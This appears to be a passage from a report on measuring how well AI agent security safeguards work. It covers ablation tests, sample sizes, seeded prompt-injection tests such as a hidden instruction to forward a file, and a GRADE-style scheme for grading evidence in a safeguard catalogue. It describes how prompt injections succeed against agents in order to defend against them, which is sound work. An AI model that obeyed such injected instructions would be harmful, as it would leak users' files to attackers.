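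The claim that the locked plan completes almost as many ordinary tasks needs its own sample-size calculation. If both versions have a true completion rate of 80%, an unpaired, one-sided test at the 5% level needs about 790 tasks per version to show that the locked plan lowers the rate by less than five percentage points. A test large enough to show the safety benefit may therefore be too small to show that the loss in task completion is acceptable.

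Showing that two versions are equally safe requires an equivalence test, like the one in the air traffic study. Gringras decided in advance to treat average differences within two percentage points as equivalent. Two of the three agent designs lowered the average safety score by 0.8 points. Both differences were statistically significant but small enough to count as equivalent.

### Finding the part that works

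If plan-then-execute passes the test, researchers can remove its features one at a time to see which matter. One version might write a plan without enforcing it, and another might read the mailbox before writing the plan.

*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) describes tests of this kind, in which each attack was run against the full defence and against the same defence with one component switched off. In four groups of attacks, every attack succeeded once the relevant component was off, so that component was necessary to stop them. If switching off a component makes no difference, the test is inconclusive, because another component or the model's own caution may be blocking the same attacks.

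A test can also miss a component's effect if earlier components leave it nothing to block. In the tests for *MutMem* (2026), a defence for agents' stored memories, an undefended agent retrieved planted text for 94 of 100 targets. The first layer removed all of this text, so the test could not measure the last layer's effect. Researchers can address this with a factorial test that includes each layer alone.

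Switching off one part of a safeguard can also change what happens to the inputs that part would have handled. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, tested a filter from their own research group on 25,000 prompts. One stage used a small model to judge borderline inputs. Removing that stage changed between 12 and 674 decisions, depending on what the software did with those inputs instead.

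The researchers then kept the stage but made it give the same answer every time. This showed that its answers could affect at most 152 decisions, all of them on attacks, so the stage could not rescue any harmless requests. Replacing its model with a much stronger one hardly changed the results either. Of the 19 layered defences the researchers reviewed, 16 had been tested by removing or isolating parts, but none by making a part give a constant answer.

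Researchers can test the email assistant this way too, by replacing the model's plan with a short list of permitted tools that is the same for every request. If harm stays as low as before, the benefit comes from having fewer tools, and the builder may not need the planning step.

### Repeating the test elsewhere

A result for one model may not hold for another. One design Gringras tested, called map-reduce, splits a question among several copies of a model and combines their answers. It is different from the security pattern of the same name. On the same sycophancy questions, it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's safety score by 16.8 percentage points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

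This design lowered the safety score by 7.3 points across all models and benchmarks, partly because the step that divided up the multiple-choice questions usually dropped the answer options. Another team could build the same design without this flaw and get a different result.

Independent teams should repeat the test in two ways. First, they should run the original code on new scenarios to check the original finding. Second, they should build the safeguard from the catalogue entry alone to check whether readers can get the same benefit. Outside adaptations of CaMeL and Progent did not. If the teams agree on a common plan, as the universities that repeated the Decorator experiment did, they can combine their data and look for conditions that change the safeguard's effect.

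Comparing a safeguard's effect on two models takes more data than detecting its effect on one. To tell whether a locked plan helps one model five points more than another, researchers need roughly twice as many runs per version on each model as they would need to detect a five-point benefit on a single model.

### Tests in real use

Even a careful laboratory test leaves out hurried users, unusual mailboxes and shortcuts that developers add later. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on three workshops that NIST held with experts from companies, universities and government. The experts repeatedly asked for guidance on field studies and other ways to monitor AI systems in use.

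A company can test the locked plan through a staged rollout, introducing it to customers in random order and comparing those who have it with those still waiting. This shows how the pattern affects real work, including how often people abandon a task or switch the safeguard off. Rare harms are much harder to measure. If harmful actions fall from ten to five per million tasks, detecting the change takes about 4.7 million independent tasks in each group. The company should randomise whole organisations rather than individual users, because colleagues share mail and attackers, but this raises the number of tasks needed. With 1,000 tasks per organisation, even a correlation of 0.001 between tasks in the same organisation doubles it.

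Making some customers wait for the new safeguard is reasonable while nobody knows whether it is better than the warning they already have. The delay becomes hard to justify if laboratory tests show a large benefit and the assistant handles payments.

**Before-and-after comparison with a control group.** If a company has already chosen who gets the safeguard, it can use the same kind of comparison as the study of restructured code. Similar customers without the safeguard show how much a new model or a wave of attacks changed the number of harmful actions for everyone. This comparison shares the study's weakness, because customers may have received the locked plan just after an unusually bad month.

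Testers can use **seeded test cases**, which are harmless imitations of an attack. For example, they can send the assistant an invitation with hidden instructions to forward a dummy file to an address the company controls. This lets them test the safeguard as customers run it, without waiting for a real attacker. It can't show how often real attacks occur or whether real attackers would use better methods.

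Ho and colleagues combined seeded cases with random assignment in a study of more than 19,500 hospital employees. Over eight months, the hospital sent them fake phishing emails. Employees in four groups received training if they clicked on a link, while those in a control group saw only an error message. On average, the trained groups' click rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's.

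The choice of email affected click rates far more than the training did. About 2% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, and 31% clicked on one about holiday policy. A hospital that sent the holiday message before the training and the password message afterwards might have credited the training with a drop of 29 percentage points.

The study also shows why researchers need to check what participants receive. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds. People who completed interactive training were 19% less likely to click later, but they may have been more careful to begin with. In two months of the study, a wrong setting caused the hospital's mail system to quarantine nearly all the test emails for part of the control group. People who never received the emails would appear to have resisted them, as would an assistant that never received a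 seeded invitation.

The hospital was already running such exercises, and staff knew about them but not when they would happen. It assured employees that the results would not affect their jobs, and the outside researchers received only anonymised data. Seeding customers' mailboxes would need similar safeguards and the customers' agreement. Testers must also make sure that a successful attack cannot expose real files or reach other people.

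Secrecy is a further obstacle. Rao and colleagues report that logs may contain personal data that companies cannot legally share without consent, and that promises to business customers may also prevent sharing. An outside evaluator could work inside the company and publish only the number of tasks and harmful actions for each version. Companies also have good reason to keep seeded attacks secret while still using them, but this makes it harder for others to judge how realistic the attacks are.

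### Identical copies and changing models

Researchers can have an agent repeat a task with no memory of earlier runs, which lets them measure how much its behaviour varies by chance. People cannot repeat a task afresh because, as *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) points out, they cannot completely forget their earlier thoughts.

But models change within months, and Vaccaro warns that a provider may change a model's behaviour without changing its name. A trial as long as the hospital's could outlast the model it was testing. So researchers should keep the scenarios, code and analysis ready to run again, and withhold some scenarios so that developers can't tune the assistant to them.

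Repeating the full comparison after every update may be impractical, but checking the lock takes only a few runs. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş propose an automatic check, run whenever developers change the code, for any stage whose answers no longer affect the outcome. For the email assistant, a similar check could attempt an unplanned tool call after each update and stop the release if the call goes through.

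## What evidence a catalogue entry should carry

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that technical safeguards for AI vary in how well they work and in how well they have been proven in the real world. Today's catalogues don't show these differences. Medicine has dealt with a similar problem for decades, because doctors need to know how far to trust the evidence for a treatment without reading every trial.

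### How medicine grades evidence

Many medical guidelines use GRADE, a system for rating the certainty of evidence about each effect of a treatment. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sets out a simplified version. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high certainty, while evidence from other studies of treatments starts at low, because treated and untreated patients in those studies may differ in ways that no statistical adjustment removes.

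Each level has a definition and a recommended wording. The definitions below follow *Navigation Support during Transitions in Care for Persons with Complex Care Needs*, and the wording follows *Efficacy and Safety of Cannabis Derivates and Their Synthetic Analogs*. Both are medical reviews that use GRADE.

| Certainty | Relation of the true effect to the estimate | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| High | Close to it | The treatment reduces the risk |
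| Moderate | Probably close, possibly very different | It probably reduces the risk |
| Low | Possibly very different | It may reduce the risk |
| Very low | Probably very different | The effect is very uncertain |

Reviewers can lower a rating for five reasons, all of which have counterparts in tests of agents.

| Reason | Counterpart in tests of agents |
|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Graders can tell which version of the agent produced a transcript |
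| Inconsistency | CaMeL, which keeps untrusted text away from an agent's plan, stopped nearly all attacks in its largest test, but an outside adaptation brought no measurable gain |
| Indirectness | Builders face attackers who adapt, but the test used a fixed list of attacks |
| Imprecision | The filter PromptArmor cut attack success by ten points in about 40 cases, so the true change could be anything from a 4-point rise to a 24-point fall |
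| Publication bias | A company publishes only the tests in which its product did well |

*Core GRADE 2* (2025) explains how to judge imprecision. Reviewers choose the smallest effect that would matter to patients and lower the rating if the confidence interval crosses it. A catalogue would need a similar threshold for each claim, such as a five-point drop in attack success.

Publication bias can greatly change how effective a treatment looks. Guyatt and colleagues cite a study of 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US drug regulator. The regulator judged 38 positive, and companies published 37 of those. Of the other 36, companies left 22 unpublished and presented 11 as positive. A doctor reading the journals would have found 51 trials, 48 of them apparently positive, although only about half of the 74 were positive. GRADE users suspect publication bias when the available studies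 are all small and industry paid for most of them. Many tests of agent defences fit that description, since the defences' developers often run them.

Reviewers can also raise a rating when an effect is large, because few confounders are strong enough to create such a large difference. If a well-conducted study without randomisation finds that a treatment at least doubles or halves a risk, they consider raising the rating one level. For a fivefold change, they consider raising it two.

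That reasoning is less convincing in security, where being the target of an attack can matter more than anything else. Suppose a criminal campaign multiplies a company's rate of incidents by 20, and hits 40% of the companies without a safeguard but only 5% of those with it. Even if the safeguard does nothing, the companies that have it will suffer

(0.95 + 0.05 × 20) / (0.60 + 0.40 × 20) ≈ 0.23

times as many incidents as the others. In medicine, a ratio of 0.23 would be a reason to consider a higher rating. For agents, it should count for little unless the researchers also know who came under attack.

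*Reorientation of the GRADE System*, a reader's letter to *The BMJ*, complains that people often use GRADE to lend credibility to flawed studies. A catalogue's grades would be open to the same misuse, so readers need to see the reasons for each grade.

### Software engineering and digital health

In 2004, Barbara Kitchenham, Tore Dybå and Magne Jørgensen proposed that software engineers adopt medicine's approach to evidence. Budgen and colleagues think the comparison with medicine can raise expectations too high. A patient in a drug trial mostly receives the treatment, whereas a programmer in an experiment has to do something creative with it, and the tasks differ between studies. They consider nursing and midwifery a closer match. They also found that few reviews in software engineering report how strong their evidence is.

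The ACM SIGSOFT Empirical Standards, which a group of software engineering researchers began publishing in 2020, list the essential and desirable features of each research method separately, so that reviewers don't reject a case study for lacking a control group. A catalogue could similarly set separate requirements for each kind of claim. A proof about an agent's code needs correct premises but not random assignment, while a claim that a pattern prevented harm needs a comparison.

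Neither approach specifies how much evidence is enough. The UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) addresses this for health apps and software. *The NICE Evidence Standards Framework for digital health and care technologies* (Unsworth, Dillon and colleagues, 2021) describes three tiers, with technologies that pose a higher potential risk requiring more evidence.

- **Tier A** covers systems with no direct effect on patients, such as ward management software. The developer needs the support of relevant professionals and a successful pilot.
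- **Tier B** covers products that inform people or help them communicate. The information must be accurate and up to date, and the developer must commit to collecting data on use.
- **Tier C** covers products that prevent, diagnose or manage disease. Software that treats or diagnoses patients needs a high-quality study with a realistic comparator, and preferably a randomised trial.

NICE also considers how serious a failure would be and whether the users are vulnerable, and may hold a product to the stricter "best practice" standard instead of the minimum one if either raises concern.

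According to *Application of the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence Evidence Standards*, people who applied the framework had trouble with its categories and with undefined terms such as "high quality data". The same diet and exercise app could fall into a lower tier for healthy people and a higher one for people with diabetes. Agents are hard to classify for the same reason, since one email assistant may send newsletters for one customer and approve payments for another. The required evidence therefore has to depend on what the agent does for a particular customer.

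### Proposals for AI safeguards

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) applied GRADE to research on specifying and enforcing safe behaviour in agents. It rated the certainty of the evidence as very low for seven of the field's nine main claims and moderate for the other two. Each of the seven rests on one or two studies in a narrow setting. A single reviewer did most of the work, and a later check found 11 relevant papers that the review had missed, so individual ratings might change, though the general picture probably wouldn't.

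Other researchers have tried to match claims to evidence. *Large Language Models at the Intersection of Software Engineering and Software Security* (2026) treats a demonstration as support only for the claim that something is feasible in the cases shown, and a controlled benchmark as support for a claim about relative performance on that benchmark. A large benchmark may measure a difference more precisely than a small trial in real use, so more realistic evidence isn't always better. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) separately records how directly a study bears on a claim and what kind of outcome the study measured.

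*AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) grades released versions of agents. It rates the quality of each safeguard from 0 to 3 and separately rates the evidence for it. A safeguard that appears only in the documentation can get a 3 for quality but nearly the lowest evidence level. Recorded runs by the developer get a higher level, and independent tests get the highest.

In a trial of the method, language models judged 30 public agents. When the judges saw the same evidence twice, they gave 27 of the 30 agents the same overall level. When the selection of evidence changed, only 11 of 22 levels stayed the same. Catalogue editors should expect the same problem and could reduce it by listing every study behind a grade.

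A safety case is a structured argument that a whole system is safe enough for a particular use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides it into claims, evidence, and arguments that connect the two. For an email assistant, the claim might be that strangers cannot obtain invoices, and the evidence might include a code review and the results of simulated attacks. A catalogue entry can supply some of that evidence, but its grade doesn't apply to the whole system. Someone still has to argue that the company's assistant resembles those tested for the entry.

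### Six grades for an entry

The grades below combine these ideas in a new way. No standards body has adopted them, and nobody has tested whether different readers would give the same entry the same grade.

| Grade | Minimum evidence | What the entry may claim |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrence only | Three independent systems use the design | Several teams thought it worth building |
| Reasoned mechanism | An explicit argument with premises that a reviewer can check | It should prevent a named action if the premises hold |
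| Demonstration | A working system, with results for every case tried | It worked in these cases |
| Controlled comparison | The same tasks with the safeguard and with a realistic alternative, measuring both harm and completed tasks | It changed harm by this much in this test |
| Independent replication with adaptive tests | A team with no stake in the result repeats the comparison, and the attackers know the safeguard | It probably reduces harm in similar systems |
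| Field evidence | A controlled comparison in real use, in addition to laboratory tests | It reduces harm in this kind of use |

A serious flaw in a study should lower the grade. For example, if researchers compare a safeguard with a design that nobody would build, the result is no stronger evidence than a demonstration. Unexplained disagreement between studies should also keep the grade down.

The order is only a rough guide. A mechanism that a reviewer has confirmed in the code may deserve more trust than a demonstration on ten chosen attacks, so an entry with both should list both. Few entries will reach the top of the order soon. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026), a survey of research on agent security, reports that evidence from real deployments is rare.

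A high grade is also not a recommendation, because the evidence may show that a pattern works poorly. Anthropic's experiment, for example, provides fairly good evidence that approval requests stop few dangerous commands. Catalogues should keep such entries, because a well-documented failure can save other teams from repeating it.

### Two entries filled in

GRADE users summarise their results in a standard table. According to HIFA's *BMJ* (2025), a forum post about the journal's series, the table gives relative and absolute effects, the certainty of each and the reasons for that rating. The next table similarly summarises the evidence for two safeguards. One is the dual LLM pattern combined with code-then-execute, which CaMeL implements. The other is the guardrails pattern from Liu and colleagues, represented by PromptGuard2, a filter that detects injected text.

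| Field | CaMeL | PromptGuard2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Fewer prompt injections succeed | Fewer prompt injections succeed |
| Comparator | The same agents without CaMeL | The same agent without a filter |
| Effect and uncertainty | Attack success 12.9% → 0.2% on average; the fall ranged from 0 to 35.6 points across models | Attack success 51.1% → 35.5%; a fall of 10 to 21 points if the 560 cases are independent |
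| Cost | 21.6 points fewer tasks completed on a separate set of professional tasks | Ordinary tasks 46.7% → 45.0%, but with 60 tasks the true change could be a 20-point fall or a 16-point rise |
| Models tested | Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | GPT-4o-mini |
| Known failures | No measurable gain in an outside adaptation; one small model returned no program | Over a third of attacks succeeded; users' tasks completed during attacks fell from 35.4% to 19.6% |
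| Conflicts of interest | One researcher helped develop CaMeL | Developers of a rival defence ran the test |
| Review date | Twelve months after the test, or when a builder changes models | Overdue, because the model is old |
| Grade | Controlled comparison | Controlled comparison |

CaMeL doesn't reach the next grade because the independent results conflict and the large test used a fixed set of attacks. The published entry for guardrails lists three products and no measurements, so its grade would be "recurrence only". Each kind of filter needs its own entry. The test of PromptGuard2 can't raise the grade of the whole pattern, because ProtectAI, another filter in the same test, blocked nearly all attacks but also nearly all useful work.

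A safeguard can look very different when its effects are given in absolute terms. CaMeL cut successful attacks by 98% in relative terms. Suppose one task in 10,000 contains an attack and the test results carry over to real use. Out of a million tasks, 100 would contain an attack, and CaMeL would prevent about 13 of those attacks from succeeding. If it also lowers task completion by 21.6 percentage points, 216,000 fewer tasks would be completed. That tradeoff could be worthwhile for an assistant that controls a company's bank account, but hardly for one that sorts newsletters.

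Some harms can be measured without a comparison group. Guyatt and colleagues make this exception for harms that only treated patients can suffer. For example, a study of more than 97,000 colonoscopies gave reliable rates of bleeding and perforation because these rarely happen within a given month to people who haven't had the procedure. Likewise, only software that locks an agent's plan can reject a call for being outside the plan, so a company can count the useful calls its software rejects for this reason without also running a version that doesn't lock the plan.

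The conflicts field should name who paid for a test as well as who ran it. An AI company that pays its own auditor creates the same kind of conflict, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) devotes an appendix to the risks.

### Does demanding evidence delay protection?

Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that a high bar for evidence can delay protection. For decades, tobacco companies called for more research while people died. AI companies also control much of the information about their own systems, so outsiders may be unable to produce the required evidence. Casper and his colleagues therefore want early rules that help uncover evidence, such as requirements to document systems and report incidents.

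*Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Bommasani et al., 2025) puts more weight on evidence as the basis for policy, but it also argues that policy should speed up the production of evidence, for example through testing before release and legal protection for outside researchers. The two papers agree on more than their titles suggest, and differ mainly in how much weight they give to the risk of acting too late and the risk of acting on poor evidence.

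Both are mostly about laws, and much of the argument concerns evidence that a danger exists. With a catalogue, the danger is often clear, and the doubt is about whether the remedy works. Waiting has a drawback here too, because editors who admitted only safeguards with a controlled comparison would have to leave out map-reduce, the action-selector and context minimisation, all of which have sound arguments behind them. Some of the 831 mitigations that Saeri and colleagues collected, such as whistleblower protection, could not be tested in a simulated mailbox.

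A weak safeguard can do harm. It takes time that a team could have spent on a better one, and it can lead managers to believe that a risky product is ready.

Labelling avoids most of this conflict, because an untested entry can appear in the catalogue at once if it is labelled "recurrence only" or "reasoned mechanism". NICE has moved in a similar direction for health technology. HTN's *NICE updates evidence standards framework to include AI and data-driven tech* (2022) reports that the revised framework includes early deployment standards for products whose evidence is still being gathered. Temporary permission can become permanent, so provisional entries need a review date that someone enforces.

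### Safeguards that seem too obvious to test

In 2003, Gordon Smith and Jill Pell published a mock review in *The BMJ* that looked for randomised trials of parachutes and found none, to make the point that some benefits are too obvious to need a trial. GRADE allows for such cases. Guyatt and colleagues mention insulin for a life-threatening complication of diabetes and adrenaline for severe allergic shock. Patients almost always did badly before these treatments, and did so much better afterwards that nobody thought a formal study worthwhile.

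Critics reply that people make the parachute comparison far too often. Michael Hayes and colleagues (2018) looked for trials of 35 medical practices that authors had compared to parachutes. Researchers had run or started trials of 22 of them, and the trials clearly supported only six practices.

Some agent safeguards need no trial. If a company removes an assistant's email tool, the assistant cannot send email with it, whatever anyone notices or decides. Asking users to approve every command does need a trial, because it depends on a tired person paying attention. People could easily have argued that approval needs no trial either, since a person who sees a dangerous command can stop it, but in Anthropic's experiment most people did not stop it.

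A trial could be useful even when nobody doubts how a safeguard works, because the safeguard can also have unexpected effects. For example, employees who lose the email tool might paste confidential text into another assistant that the company doesn't control.

Robert Yeh and colleagues (2018) ran a trial in which 23 people jumped from aircraft parked on the ground, wearing either a parachute or an empty backpack. Nobody in either group was hurt. A trial can't show a benefit if the participants are in no danger, and the test of CaMeL on GPT-5.5 had the same problem.

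### Can proof replace testing?

For a narrow property, such as "the software never runs a call outside the plan", a proof is better evidence than any number of tests, because it covers every possible input.

The difficulty is choosing the right property and stating it correctly. Dantas and colleagues report that when language models translated written requirements into a formal planning language, about 96% of the translations followed the language's grammar, but only 25% to 34% had the right meaning. If a rule is mistranslated, a verifier can still prove that an agent satisfies it, but the proof won't show that the agent meets the original requirement.

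Safe individual steps also don't guarantee a good outcome. In one study that Dantas and colleagues discuss, software blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions by agents that handled customers' transactions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes, such as making up identifiers. The study tested enforcement, not a proof, but a proof that covers single actions would leave the same gap. Dantas and colleagues note that this is a single study and that its result needs replication.

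Methods that check whole plans have so far handled plans of roughly 5 to 30 actions. An entry can use a proof in place of tests, but only for the exact property proved. It still needs a comparison that measures harm and another that measures how much work the agent gets done.

### When evidence expires

Lee and colleagues point out that many companies build on a model that someone else owns and can update without notice, which undermines earlier evidence. Aircraft software, by contrast, stays fixed after certification. Under the strict rules that Naik and colleagues propose, a result lapses when the agent's developer releases a new version, results from runs also lapse when the underlying model changes, and everything must be reassessed after twelve months.

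Such rules suit a rating of one product, but they could damage a catalogue. Models change so often that the evidence for most entries would soon become invalid, and small teams couldn't afford to replace it. Builders can also still learn from old results, especially if attacks rarely succeeded on any of several models, as with CaMeL.

A better rule is to let each part of an entry expire when the thing it depends on changes. A proof about the software around a model remains valid until someone changes that software. The size of an effect becomes doubtful when the model or the attackers change. The entry should then label it "not confirmed on current models" and keep the old figures visible.

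A short test can show whether a full one is urgent. Suppose 0.2% of attacks succeeded against a safeguard on the old model, and a builder runs 100 independent attacks on the new one. If the success rate hasn't changed, the chance of two or more successes is about 2%. If it has risen to 5%, the chance is about 96%. Two successes would therefore be a good reason to suspend the grade and repeat the comparison. The test should include new attacks, because the new model's developers may have trained it on the old attacks.

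### How much evidence is enough for provisional use

A builder can't always wait for a better grade. Let *q* be the probability that a safeguard works, *L* the yearly loss from the harm it is meant to prevent, *r* the share of that loss it prevents if it works, and *C* its yearly cost, including lost tasks. Using it is worthwhile on average if

*qrL* > *C*, so *q* > *C* / (*rL*)

Suppose an assistant that pays bills is likely to lose $200,000 a year to fraud, and each of two safeguards would halve that loss if it worked. A limit on payment size costs $5,000 a year, so it is worth trying if it has more than a 5% chance of working. A locked plan costs $60,000 a year in unfinished tasks, so it needs more than a 60% chance. A plausible mechanism may be enough evidence for the payment limit, but the locked plan needs a controlled comparison.

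A safeguard needs less evidence when the possible harm is more severe, because a larger *L* can make even a doubtful safeguard worth its cost. Taken too far, this reasoning would justify almost any safeguard, since a large enough imagined disaster outweighs any doubt. Builders should therefore compare a safeguard with other uses of the same money, and with not giving the agent the dangerous tool at all.

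Reversibility matters because a team risks little by trying a safeguard it can switch off, whereas rebuilding the whole assistant around a pattern is a much bigger commitment.

The bar is far higher when a company uses a safeguard to justify giving an agent more power. Suppose the payment limit persuades managers to let the assistant run the payroll, and this would cost an extra $1 million a year if the limit doesn't work. Leaving aside what the payroll work is worth, the condition becomes

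100,000*q* > 5,000 + 1,000,000(1 − *q*)

The limit now needs a 91% chance of working instead of 5%, although the safeguard and the evidence for it are the same.

These considerations suggest the following minimum grades, which are part of the same proposed synthesis.

| Decision | Minimum grade for provisional use |
|---|---|
| Add a cheap safeguard that is easy to remove, without giving the agent new powers | Reasoned mechanism |
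| Add a safeguard that is expensive, hard to remove or likely to block useful work | Controlled comparison |
| Remove another safeguard or give the agent new powers, where people can undo any harm | Independent replication with adaptive tests |
| Do the same where harm could be severe and permanent | Field evidence from less dangerous work, plus a limit on the damage that doesn't depend on the safeguard |
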